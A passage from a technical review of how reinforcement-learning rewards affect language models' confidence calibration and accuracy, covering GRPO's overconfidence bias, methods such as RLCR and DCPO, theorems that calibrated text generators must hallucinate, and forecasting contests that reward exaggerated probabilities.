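Correctness-only training also concentrates the model's probability on single answers. If a question has three candidate answers with 50%, 30% and 20% chances of being right, a model that picks among them in those proportions is right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while a model that always picks the first is right 50% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards always picking the first answer, although that answer is still only 50% likely to be right. This removes one sign of doubt, which is variation between repeated attempts. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays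 in three attempts, but a model at the end of this process would give the same wrong date each time.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim more strongly that the best policy always puts all its probability on one correct response. This holds only where there is a single correct response, because their appendix shows that any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. Still, as they trained Qwen3-8B for correctness on mathematics, its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%.

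A model that reasons in writing has a further problem if its confidence is read from the probability of its final answer. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration Aware*, tested Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a prompt is safe. Before any additional training, they sampled 64 responses per question. In at least 94% of the responses, the model gave its answer token (the word or letter that states the answer) a probability above 99%.

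To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning taken from another question, which led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 100%. The answer token apparently copies the conclusion of the text before it. Its probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning reached a conclusion, and is only weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

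Yaldiz and colleagues infer that correctness-only training can't fix the overconfidence, because the model never produces a calibrated response to reinforce. That is one obstacle, but even if the model did produce one, the response would earn no extra reward for being calibrated.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate labelled answers, produced much better calibration than correctness-only training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error of 0.06 and an accuracy of 81.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 0.15 and 83.8% after correctness-only training. The paper describes this as a trade-off, but the fine-tuned model answered immediately while the other reasoned first, which could account for the whole difference in accuracy.

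### How a training algorithm can spoil a proper score

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to give the probability of a yes/no event and rewarded them with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. The models were overconfident because of a detail of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used in most of the experiments in this section. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely.

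Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model samples two forecasts, 69% and 71%. The 71% forecast scores 0.029 better than the other if the event happens and 0.067 worse if it doesn't. Weighted by 70% and 30%, these differences cancel, so training correctly favours neither forecast.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between scores, so with two responses, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 71% forecast now gets 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average, so training makes it more likely. A forecast of 91% has the same average advantage over one of 89%, so training keeps pushing the forecast higher. When the forecasts in a group are close together, the division effectively turns the logarithmic score into the absolute error, which rewards claims of certainty.

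The experiments match this arithmetic. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO pushed the forecasts to the highest or lowest value available, with an ECE of 0.24. Without the division, the ECE was below 0.01. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. Removing the division eliminated nearly all the overconfidence, lowering the ECE from 0.29 to at most 0.04, and accuracy was 67% or 68% either way. Two other algorithms, including the older PPO (proximal policy optimisation), also gave good calibration.

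### A joint reward that cost about one point

Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained with RLCR, their joint reward, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. The next table compares RLCR with other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. The last two columns are averages over six datasets that the model didn't train on.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other data | ECE, other data |
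|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness only, then Brier score on the confidence part | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR's accuracy was 0.9 points lower than that of correctness-only training, and each accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Damani and colleagues made three similar comparisons, and RLCR was less accurate in all of them, by 0.9 points with Qwen3-8B, 0.4 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.2 when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics instead. A real loss of half a point would fit these results well, but they don't rule out no loss at all.

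On the other datasets, RLCR was 2.3 points ahead overall. Nearly all of this lead comes from two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K, where it led by more than 6 points. Correctness-only training on HotpotQA lowered the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 46.8% to 38.6%, while RLCR lowered it only to 45.4%.

Calibration on unfamiliar questions was still poor. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model had an expected calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-only model. The correctness-only model's error was low because its confidence was close to 100% on every question and the test was easy enough that it got 91% right.

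The row with a second model helps show whether estimating confidence uses up capacity that a model needs for its task. Damani and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the first model's answers were right. This can't lower accuracy, since the first model doesn't change, but it takes twice as many parameters. RLCR trained one model to do both, and that model lost at most a little accuracy and was better calibrated than the pair. The pair's one advantage on mathematics was a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. These results show little sign that a model of this size lacks the capacity for both tasks.

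The method in the fourth row adapts an idea from *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with a clipped logarithmic score and no separate reward for correctness. Restricting the reward to the text after the answer protects accuracy, but the resulting model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well than RLCR's did, with an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model trained only for correctness is a poor starting point because its outputs have become too uniform.

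The abstention reward gave 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. The accuracy in the table comes from a test whose instructions forbade abstaining, so it shows what the model could still do when it had to answer. The model kept its accuracy but remained badly overconfident. This reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. A model that learns to abstain on hard questions also gets less practice at solving them.

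RLCR can partly replace the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used, which requires asking every question twice. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 with one response per question, compared with 0.50 for the model trained only on correctness. This signal is weak, but the RLCR model was trained on a different kind of question.

The RLCR model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, which made its responses on HotpotQA 249 tokens long rather than 92. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens, got 61.7% right and had an ECE of 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

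Stated confidence can also raise accuracy. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, weighting votes by the confidence stated with each answer gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote, averaged over seven datasets.

One variant did lose a lot of accuracy. Before training on mathematics with RLCR, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the fine-tuning and 52.5% for correctness-only training. When they read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to put numbers there for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%, so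 most of the loss came from this formatting error.

### The same reward on harder mathematics

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and got a less favourable result for RLCR. Their tests include the AMC school competitions and the 2024 and 2025 editions of the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year.

| Test | Correctness only | Correctness only, asked for a confidence | RLCR |
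|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, which is about two of the exam's 30 problems. They ran each model through the exam four times, for 120 answers per model. If all those answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

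The size of the accuracy loss also depends on the baseline. Asking the correctness-only model for a confidence, without changing its parameters, lowered its average from 60.4% to 57.4%. RLCR's 56.5% is only 0.9 points below that, the same gap that Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA, and RLCR was ahead on three of the five tests. But the request for a confidence can't fully account for RLCR's lower average, because RLCR was trained with that request throughout and the correctness-only model was not. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), was also trained with the request and averaged 60.8%, with 41.6% on AIME 2024.

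In their other experiments, RLCR also scored below correctness-only training on all five tests with Qwen3-14B and with Llama-3.1-8B, and on three coding tests with Qwen3-8B. The clearest case is Llama on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 36.3% to 28.8%. With 500 problems, a drop that size is much harder to attribute to chance. Ma and colleagues don't say whether they also asked the correctness-only models to state a confidence, so some of the losses may come from that request.

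Dividing by the standard deviation may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues include this division in their formula for GRPO and don't mention removing it for RLCR. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the rewards are close together, so the division would magnify the push towards 100% confidence in the first case and 0% in the second. Their RLCR model did end up stating mostly extreme values, whereas the one that Damani and colleagues trained without the division used the whole range. Nobody has yet run an experiment to settle this in either team's setup, so it remains a guess.

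### What the gradient-conflict proof shows

Ma and colleagues explain the losses with a proof about gradients, the directions in which small changes to a model's parameters raise some quantity fastest. They argue that in an overconfident model the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions, so a step that improves one harms the other.

The proof concerns a single question. Each response y that the model might write is right, R(y) = 1, or wrong, R(y) = 0, and has a confidence φ(y) between 0 and 1. Averaging R over the possible responses gives the model's accuracy on the question, and averaging φ gives its confidence. The proof makes two assumptions:

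1. The average confidence is higher than the accuracy.
2. Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive.

Making right responses more likely then raises the average confidence as well, while better calibration requires lowering it. The overlap between the two gradients comes out as

−(slope of the calibration loss) × Cov(R, φ),

which is negative because both factors in the product are positive for an overconfident model.

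Suppose a model gives the right answer with 90% confidence in 30% of its attempts and a wrong answer with 70% confidence in the rest. Its accuracy is 30% and its average confidence is 76%. If it can change only how often it gives each response, it can lower its average confidence only by giving the wrong answer more often.

A model whose confidence is the probability of its own answer tokens is in roughly this position, because it can't become less confident in an answer without becoming less likely to give it. A model that writes its confidence as a number after its answer can instead give both answers as often as before and write "30%" after each, which makes it perfectly calibrated on this question and leaves its accuracy at 30%. The steepest path to lower confidence during training may still change the answers, but the model can become less confident without changing them.

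The proof also treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although accuracy changes when the responses do. If the model in the example gives the wrong answer 10 points more often, its confidence falls from 76% to 74%, but its accuracy falls from 30% to 20%, so the gap between them grows from 46 points to 54. If it gives the right answer 10 points more often, the gap shrinks to 38. In general, moving a point of probability from a wrong response to a right one raises accuracy by a full point and average confidence by at most a point, so it never makes an overconfident model worse calibrated, as measured by this gap.

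A training method can still behave as the proof describes if it treats the observed accuracy as fixed and lowers confidence towards it. The proof therefore shows one way that calibration and accuracy can interfere with each other during training, but not that a model can't achieve both. The conflict in its formula disappears once confidence equals accuracy, because the slope of the loss is then zero.

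### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

DCPO is meant to prevent this interference. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Only the tokens before the marker get the ordinary reward for correctness, and only the tokens after it get a reward for calibration. The calibration reward, whatever its form, therefore does not push the model toward worse answers that make its confidence easier to state.

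On the five mathematics tests, DCPO averaged 60.8%, against 60.4% for correctness-only training. Its ECE was 0.13, against 0.37 when the correctness-only model had to state a confidence. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two training signals and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.26. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, which suggests that mixing the signals made training less effective rather than trading accuracy for calibration.

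The separation isn't complete, because the same parameters produce both parts of the response. If the model had lacked capacity, learning to state its confidence could still have made its answers worse. DCPO's accuracy results show no sign of this, either with Qwen3-8B or with the two other models that Ma and colleagues tried.

It is less clear whether DCPO trains honesty, because its calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule. GRPO samples eight responses to each problem. For each response, DCPO sets a target halfway between that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the eight that were right. It then penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target.

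Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and 70% of the answers in its group are right. The target is then 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.35 if it is wrong. The expected absolute distance is smallest at the more likely target, so the model does best to state 85%. If both figures are 30% instead, it does best to state 15%. In each case, the expected reward is highest for a report halfway between the honest one and certainty. Squaring the distance would fix this, because the best report would then be the average target, 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70.

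Ma and colleagues prove that their approach gives the right confidence under a strictly proper score, but the theorem doesn't cover the reward they used. DCPO still had a slightly lower average ECE than RLCR, whose reward is strictly proper. Ma and colleagues also tried using only the group's share of right answers as the target. The best report is then close to the model's true success rate on the problem, but the ECE was worse, at 0.21. After about 120 training steps, a model's behaviour evidently depends on much more than which report is optimal under the reward. DCPO is therefore good evidence that separating the rewards can protect accuracy, but weaker evidence that a model trained this way reports what it believes.

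### How large the loss is across experiments

Wu and colleagues used the same formula as RLCR, and accuracy rose on AIME 2024, the exam on which Ma and colleagues found a drop. Wu's group trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO, one of the algorithms that Bereket and Leskovec found to be free of the overconfidence bias. The model scored 75.5% on AIME 2024 with the joint reward and 70.5% with correctness-only training. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, it scored 39.5% and 36.1%, respectively.

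The gain on BeyondAIME may be mostly chance, because another model that Wu and colleagues trained for correctness alone scored 38.7%. That model took its confidence from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. The critic was very well calibrated, as expected of a network trained to minimise squared error. Its smoothed ECE was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the confidence trained with the joint reward. Correctness-only training with PPO thus also produces a calibrated estimate, although the model doesn't include this estimate in its answers to users.

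The critic was less useful on unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, the smoothed ECE was 0.67 for the critic, 0.46 for the stated confidence after joint training and 0.82 for the untrained model. The trained models had trained only on mathematics, and none of the models got more than 6% of the questions right. Training on mathematics still improved calibration somewhat on questions the models could rarely answer.

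Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison between RLCR and correctness-only training with three models in *RL-ARC*. The next table shows their results alongside those of the other teams, averaged where a team used several tests of the same kind. For Ma and colleagues' Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the baseline is the one that had to state a confidence. Wu and colleagues' results are for the BeyondAIME problems and use smoothed ECE.

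| Team | Model | Tests | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, joint reward | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36, 0.23 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38, 0.09 |
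| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 0.43, 0.07 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40, 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32, 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (R1 distilled) | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35, 0.29 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37, 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 0.22, 0.14 |
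| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 0.55, 0.33 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 0.29, 0.19 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 36.1% | 39.5% | 0.56, 0.18 |

ECE improved in every row, and accuracy fell in all but one. Most of the losses are about 2 points or less, and four are larger than 3. The rows aren't independent, and eight of them come from Ma and colleagues and from Lee and Lee, who were comparing RLCR with their own methods and so had less reason to tune it carefully. Even so, twelve losses in thirteen comparisons make it likely that this reward, in its plain form, usually lowers accuracy a little. The size of the loss depends heavily on the setup. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2 points on mathematics when one team trained it and 2.0 when another did, although both used problems from the same collection.

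Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, recovers part of the loss. The model outputs two confidence scores, one for its answer and one for its reasoning. RL-ARC adds a penalty for the squared difference between the scores when the answer is right, and for the square of the reasoning score when the answer is wrong. With the distilled Llama model, accuracy on mathematics was 56.7%, compared with 52.1% for RLCR and 59.5% for correctness-only training, and the ECE fell to 0.25. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was within 0.4 points of correctness-only training.

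These penalties also make the reward improper. If both had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 58% confidence in its answer. Smaller weights distort the stated confidence less. The lower ECE may come partly from this bias, since lowering stated confidence improves the calibration of a model that is still overconfident.

Yaldiz and colleagues found a similar pattern with answer tokens. Their method trains the model to give its answer a probability near 100% when that answer is right and to spread the probability evenly over the options when that answer is wrong. They compared it with correctness-only training in twelve cases, and ECE improved in all of them. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 2.7 points lower with the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points lower with the largest. In the other ten comparisons, accuracy was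 at most 0.4 points lower and often higher.

That method also leaves some overconfidence in place by design. In a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", a model with an 80% chance of being right would learn to give its answer a probability of 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. The method lowers the probability of a wrong answer only to 50%, because going lower could make the final token contradict the reasoning before it.

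All of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. The tasks were short factual questions, multiple-choice questions, content moderation, mathematics, code that a program can test, and one kind of biology experiment. In each task, a grader can mark a whole response as right or wrong. A larger model might have more capacity to learn both accuracy and calibration, but the only model in the table above 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B, lost 4.5 points with RLCR and none with DCPO.

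## Calibrated text generation and false statements

Calibration can also describe how often a language model writes each possible text. A model calibrated in this sense must sometimes make false statements, so calibration seems to conflict with truthfulness.

A model is calibrated as a text generator if the statements it makes with a given probability, such as one in a million each, have the same average probability in the kind of writing it learned from. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies this definition to facts rather than individual words, because there are many ways to write the same fact. One of its examples is a post about somebody called Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that imitates their writing well will too, but nearly every such sentence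 it makes up will be false.

### Why pretraining leads to this calibration

Pretraining pushes a model towards this kind of calibration because rescaling probabilities that are too high or too low reduces the loss. Kalai and colleagues make this argument precise for a weak form of calibration. A text is "likely" here if the model gives it a probability above a chosen cut-off. If 60% of real texts are likely but only 50% of the model's own texts are, the model can be adjusted by multiplying the probability of every likely text by a factor s and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so a slightly larger s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 1.5, where the model also writes these likely texts 60% of the time.

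The size of this slope is the model's miscalibration at that cut-off. Kalai and colleagues call it δ, and it is 0.1 in the example. A large model can make such a simple adjustment, so training should leave δ small. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

### A lower limit on false statements

Kalai and Vempala consider an ideal case in which the training data contain no errors and each document states at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, so knowing some of them doesn't help a model to work out the others. With n training documents, they prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

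rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are small when there is a lot of data and there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The first term comes from an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that a randomly chosen training example appears nowhere else in the data equals the share of examples that occur once. This share is close to the chance that the next example from the same source will be new. So if 20% of the examples occur once, about 20% of future examples will state new facts. A calibrated model has to generate statements absent from its training data about as often as they occur in its sources, and the training data doesn't show which of them are true.

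The limit can't be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that repeats known facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unfamiliar statement at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements is no higher than the share of facts seen once.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and may say "I don't know". They did this by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a text is valid. Suppose there are V valid texts and E plausible false ones. An examiner mixes real texts and randomly chosen false ones in equal numbers, then uses the language model to sort them, calling a text valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E. Then

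error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the examiner sorts wrongly. δ is the model's miscalibration at the cut-off of 1/E.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the examiner classifies a false text as valid, the model generates that text with probability above 1/E. The same text has probability 1/(2E) in the mixture, because false texts make up half of it. Such texts therefore contribute at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

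The examiner can also call a valid text false because the model gives it too low a probability. Suppose such texts make up 20% of real writing. They are then 10% of the mixture, which doubles to 20%. If the model is calibrated, 20% of its output must also fall below the cut-off. Nearly all of that 20% must be false, because it can include at most V valid texts, and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/E.

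### Birthdays that appear once

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts 2/364, because each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". It also subtracts δ and an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The allowance is about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million examples but nearly 12 points for one million, so the 20% figure assumes a very large dataset.

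In a simplified case, a model is asked for people's birthdays. It has learned the answers to 80% of the questions from sources that always give the right date. It has seen nothing about the other people, whose birthdays are spread evenly over the year.

| Reply about the other people | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | δ |
|---|---|---|
| A date chosen at random | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always "1 January" | 19.9% | 0.20 |
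| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 |

Only the random guesser is calibrated as a text generator. Miscalibration makes it possible to avoid errors but doesn't guarantee it, since a generator that always outputs "1 January" is miscalibrated and makes just as many errors as the random guesser.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem of false statements, because a calibrated model generates that phrase only as often as the writers it imitates. Obituary writers usually know their subject's birthday, so a model imitating them will rarely generate "I don't know", even when it lacks the date.

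The bound covers only some errors. Most capital cities appear many times in the training data, so the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause this.

### Why a truthful model should fail this test

Kalai and colleagues remark that models with alignment training should not hallucinate and hence "should be poorly calibrated". In the table's example, the model can avoid errors only by saying "I don't know" on 20% of questions where its sources give a date. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that false statements are inevitable only for pretrained models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else.

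The remark is about how often the model writes each text, not the confidence it states. Suppose that, for each of many people, the model's evidence gives one date a 30% chance of being right and seven other dates a 10% chance each. A calibrated text generator writes the leading date 30% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It is right only 16% of the time (0.3² + 7 × 0.1²), and it states every date without qualification.

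A model that always gives the most likely date and adds "30%" is right 30% of the time, so its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it is badly miscalibrated as a text generator, because it always writes that date, which is correct for only 30% of these people. The policy that is best for both accuracy and stated confidence therefore has to break the kind of calibration the theorem is about.

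The evidence that Kalai and colleagues cite mixes the two kinds of calibration. OpenAI published graphs showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala present this drop as a tradeoff for fewer false statements, while noting that the test measured a different kind of calibration from theirs. Their theorem does not explain the drop, because a model can decline to invent birthdays and still give sensible probabilities to options A to D. The way OpenAI trained GPT-4 is a likelier cause.

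Kalai and colleagues object on practical grounds to relying on stated confidence, because some users ignore warnings. For those users, withholding a doubtful answer may be safer than marking it "30%".

### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how many facts appeared once in the training data. They started with very simple models that predict each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title and so on) from the item before it. As the share of training records that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which would explain why the share of false records rose only half as fast.

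Researchers trained small language models on invented biographies and repeated some of the examples so that the models would write those facts too often. With T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, while it kept improving slowly in a model trained without the repetition.

The method is not reliable, however. In two versions of GPT-2, which has the same basic design as most current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns think that when the method works, it makes the model draw more of its output from facts it has learned well. They warn that the model could also bring up the repeated facts too often.

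### Never being wrong and saying everything that is true

A model that writes only "I am a language model" never makes a false statement. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses this example to show that avoiding errors is easy if a model may say very little. It is harder to write only valid texts (validity) while being able to write all of them (breadth).

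Suppose that whole numbers stand in for texts, and that either all of them are valid, including the negative ones, or only those from some unknown minimum upwards. A learner sees only valid numbers, one at a time. It can always avoid errors by naming a number above the largest it has seen, but then it never uses the lower ones. If the lowest number so far is −5, it can't tell whether −6 is valid. If it settles on −5 as the minimum, −6 may turn up next, and the same can happen with each new minimum it settles on. No method guarantees that the learner will eventually be able to produce all the valid numbers and no others.

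Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that validity alone is eventually achievable for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one. Their method first generates too broadly and makes errors, then keeps narrowing its output. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that achieving both validity and full breadth is impossible for most interesting collections of languages, and their proof covers models that generate one token at a time.

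Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found a method that preserves some breadth. It eventually produces only valid output while covering a positive fraction of the language. Researchers are still studying how large that fraction can be, including in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

Examples of invalid texts remove the conflict. In the number game, the learner can assume that every number is valid until it sees an invalid one, after which only finitely many limits are possible. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such examples make both aims achievable for any list of languages, and they suggest that feedback after pretraining can provide them.

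These theorems also use a stricter standard than most users would. A model fails under them if it has any chance, however small, of writing an invalid text, so they don't establish how often a good model has to be wrong.

Abstaining gives up breadth to gain validity, but the lost breadth can matter little. In the birthday example, random guessing has full breadth because it can produce any true date, but each guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Answering "I don't know" instead therefore loses only a rare lucky answer. When the model has evidence about the date, it can keep more breadth by giving a date with its probability or by listing several candidates. Both replies mention possible dates without asserting a false one.

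### Training a model to list its candidates

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The model earns 1 point for each right answer and loses the average squared error of its three confidences. For each answer, this is the joint reward with k = 1/3, which is in the safe range, so the reward gives no incentive to list bad answers deliberately.

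The table compares this training with RLCR, which uses the joint reward for a single answer. Puri and colleagues sampled three responses from the RLCR model to make a set of the same size. DDXPlus contains medical cases in which several diagnoses may count as correct, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. The HotpotQA questions lack one or both of the texts needed to answer them. Each cell lists the RLCR result first.

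| Test | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | ECE of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65, 0.77 | 55%, 43% | 0.02, 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, texts missing | 0.22, 0.27 | 17%, 19% | 0.13, 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.89, 1.38 | 27%, 48% | 0.53, 0.37 |

Listing candidates produced more correct answers on all three tests. It also used fewer tokens, with 510 per set on DDXPlus compared with 1,378 for three separate responses. Part of the advantage in correct answers comes from variety, since only half of the RLCR model's answers on DDXPlus were distinct.

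On DDXPlus, the first answer in the list was 12 points less accurate than the RLCR model's single answer. The task doesn't require this loss, because a list of the three most likely diagnoses includes the most likely one. But the reward is the same wherever a right answer appears in the list, so training is less focused on getting the first one right. The large gain on MBPP is less impressive than it looks, because the RLCR model did worse there than the untrained model did when asked for three answers (27% versus 37%).

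Calibration got worse on HotpotQA. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 100%, although one of the three was right only 27% of the time. Lower numbers would have earned a higher reward, but the model didn't learn to use them. Assigning 19%, 4% and 4% to the answers every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.08, compared with the trained model's 0.12.

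## Forecasting tournaments that reward only the winner

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. But many contests award a prize only to the entrant with the best score, so entrants have reason to maximize their chance of finishing first instead.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the lower Brier score wins. If both report 60%, they tie, and a coin toss decides the winner, so each wins half the time. If one reports 61% instead, she has the better score whenever the event happens, so she wins 60% of the time. Her lie worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

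Her rival can reply with 62%, and the two keep raising their reports until both reach 100%. Neither then gains by going lower, because a report of 99% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 40% chance. Each forecaster wins half the time, as they did when both were honest. But the audience now hears "100%" from both, and the forecasters' expected Brier scores have worsened from 0.24 to 0.40.

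Honest reporting is an even worse strategy when there are more entrants. If ten entrants share a 60% belief and all report it, each wins 10% of the time. If one of them reports 61% instead, that entrant wins 60% of the time. Reporting 59% wins 40% of the time, so even misreporting in the less likely direction quadruples the chance of winning. In one stable outcome, six entrants report 100% and four report 0%. Each still wins 10% of the time, and would win less often by switching to the other extreme and never by reporting anything in between. The ten reports average 60%, which matches the shared belief even though no entrant reports it.

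Adding more questions doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the two rivals forecast 100 independent events, each of which they think is 60% likely, and one of them is honest. If the other says 61% on just three questions and 60% on the rest, she wins whenever at least two of those three events happen, which is 64.8% of the time. If she says 61% on every question, she wins only about 46% of the time, because at least 61 of the events have to happen.

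### Exaggeration when rank matters

Most forecasters care about their score as well as their rank, and they don't know exactly what their rivals will say. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating a rival. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

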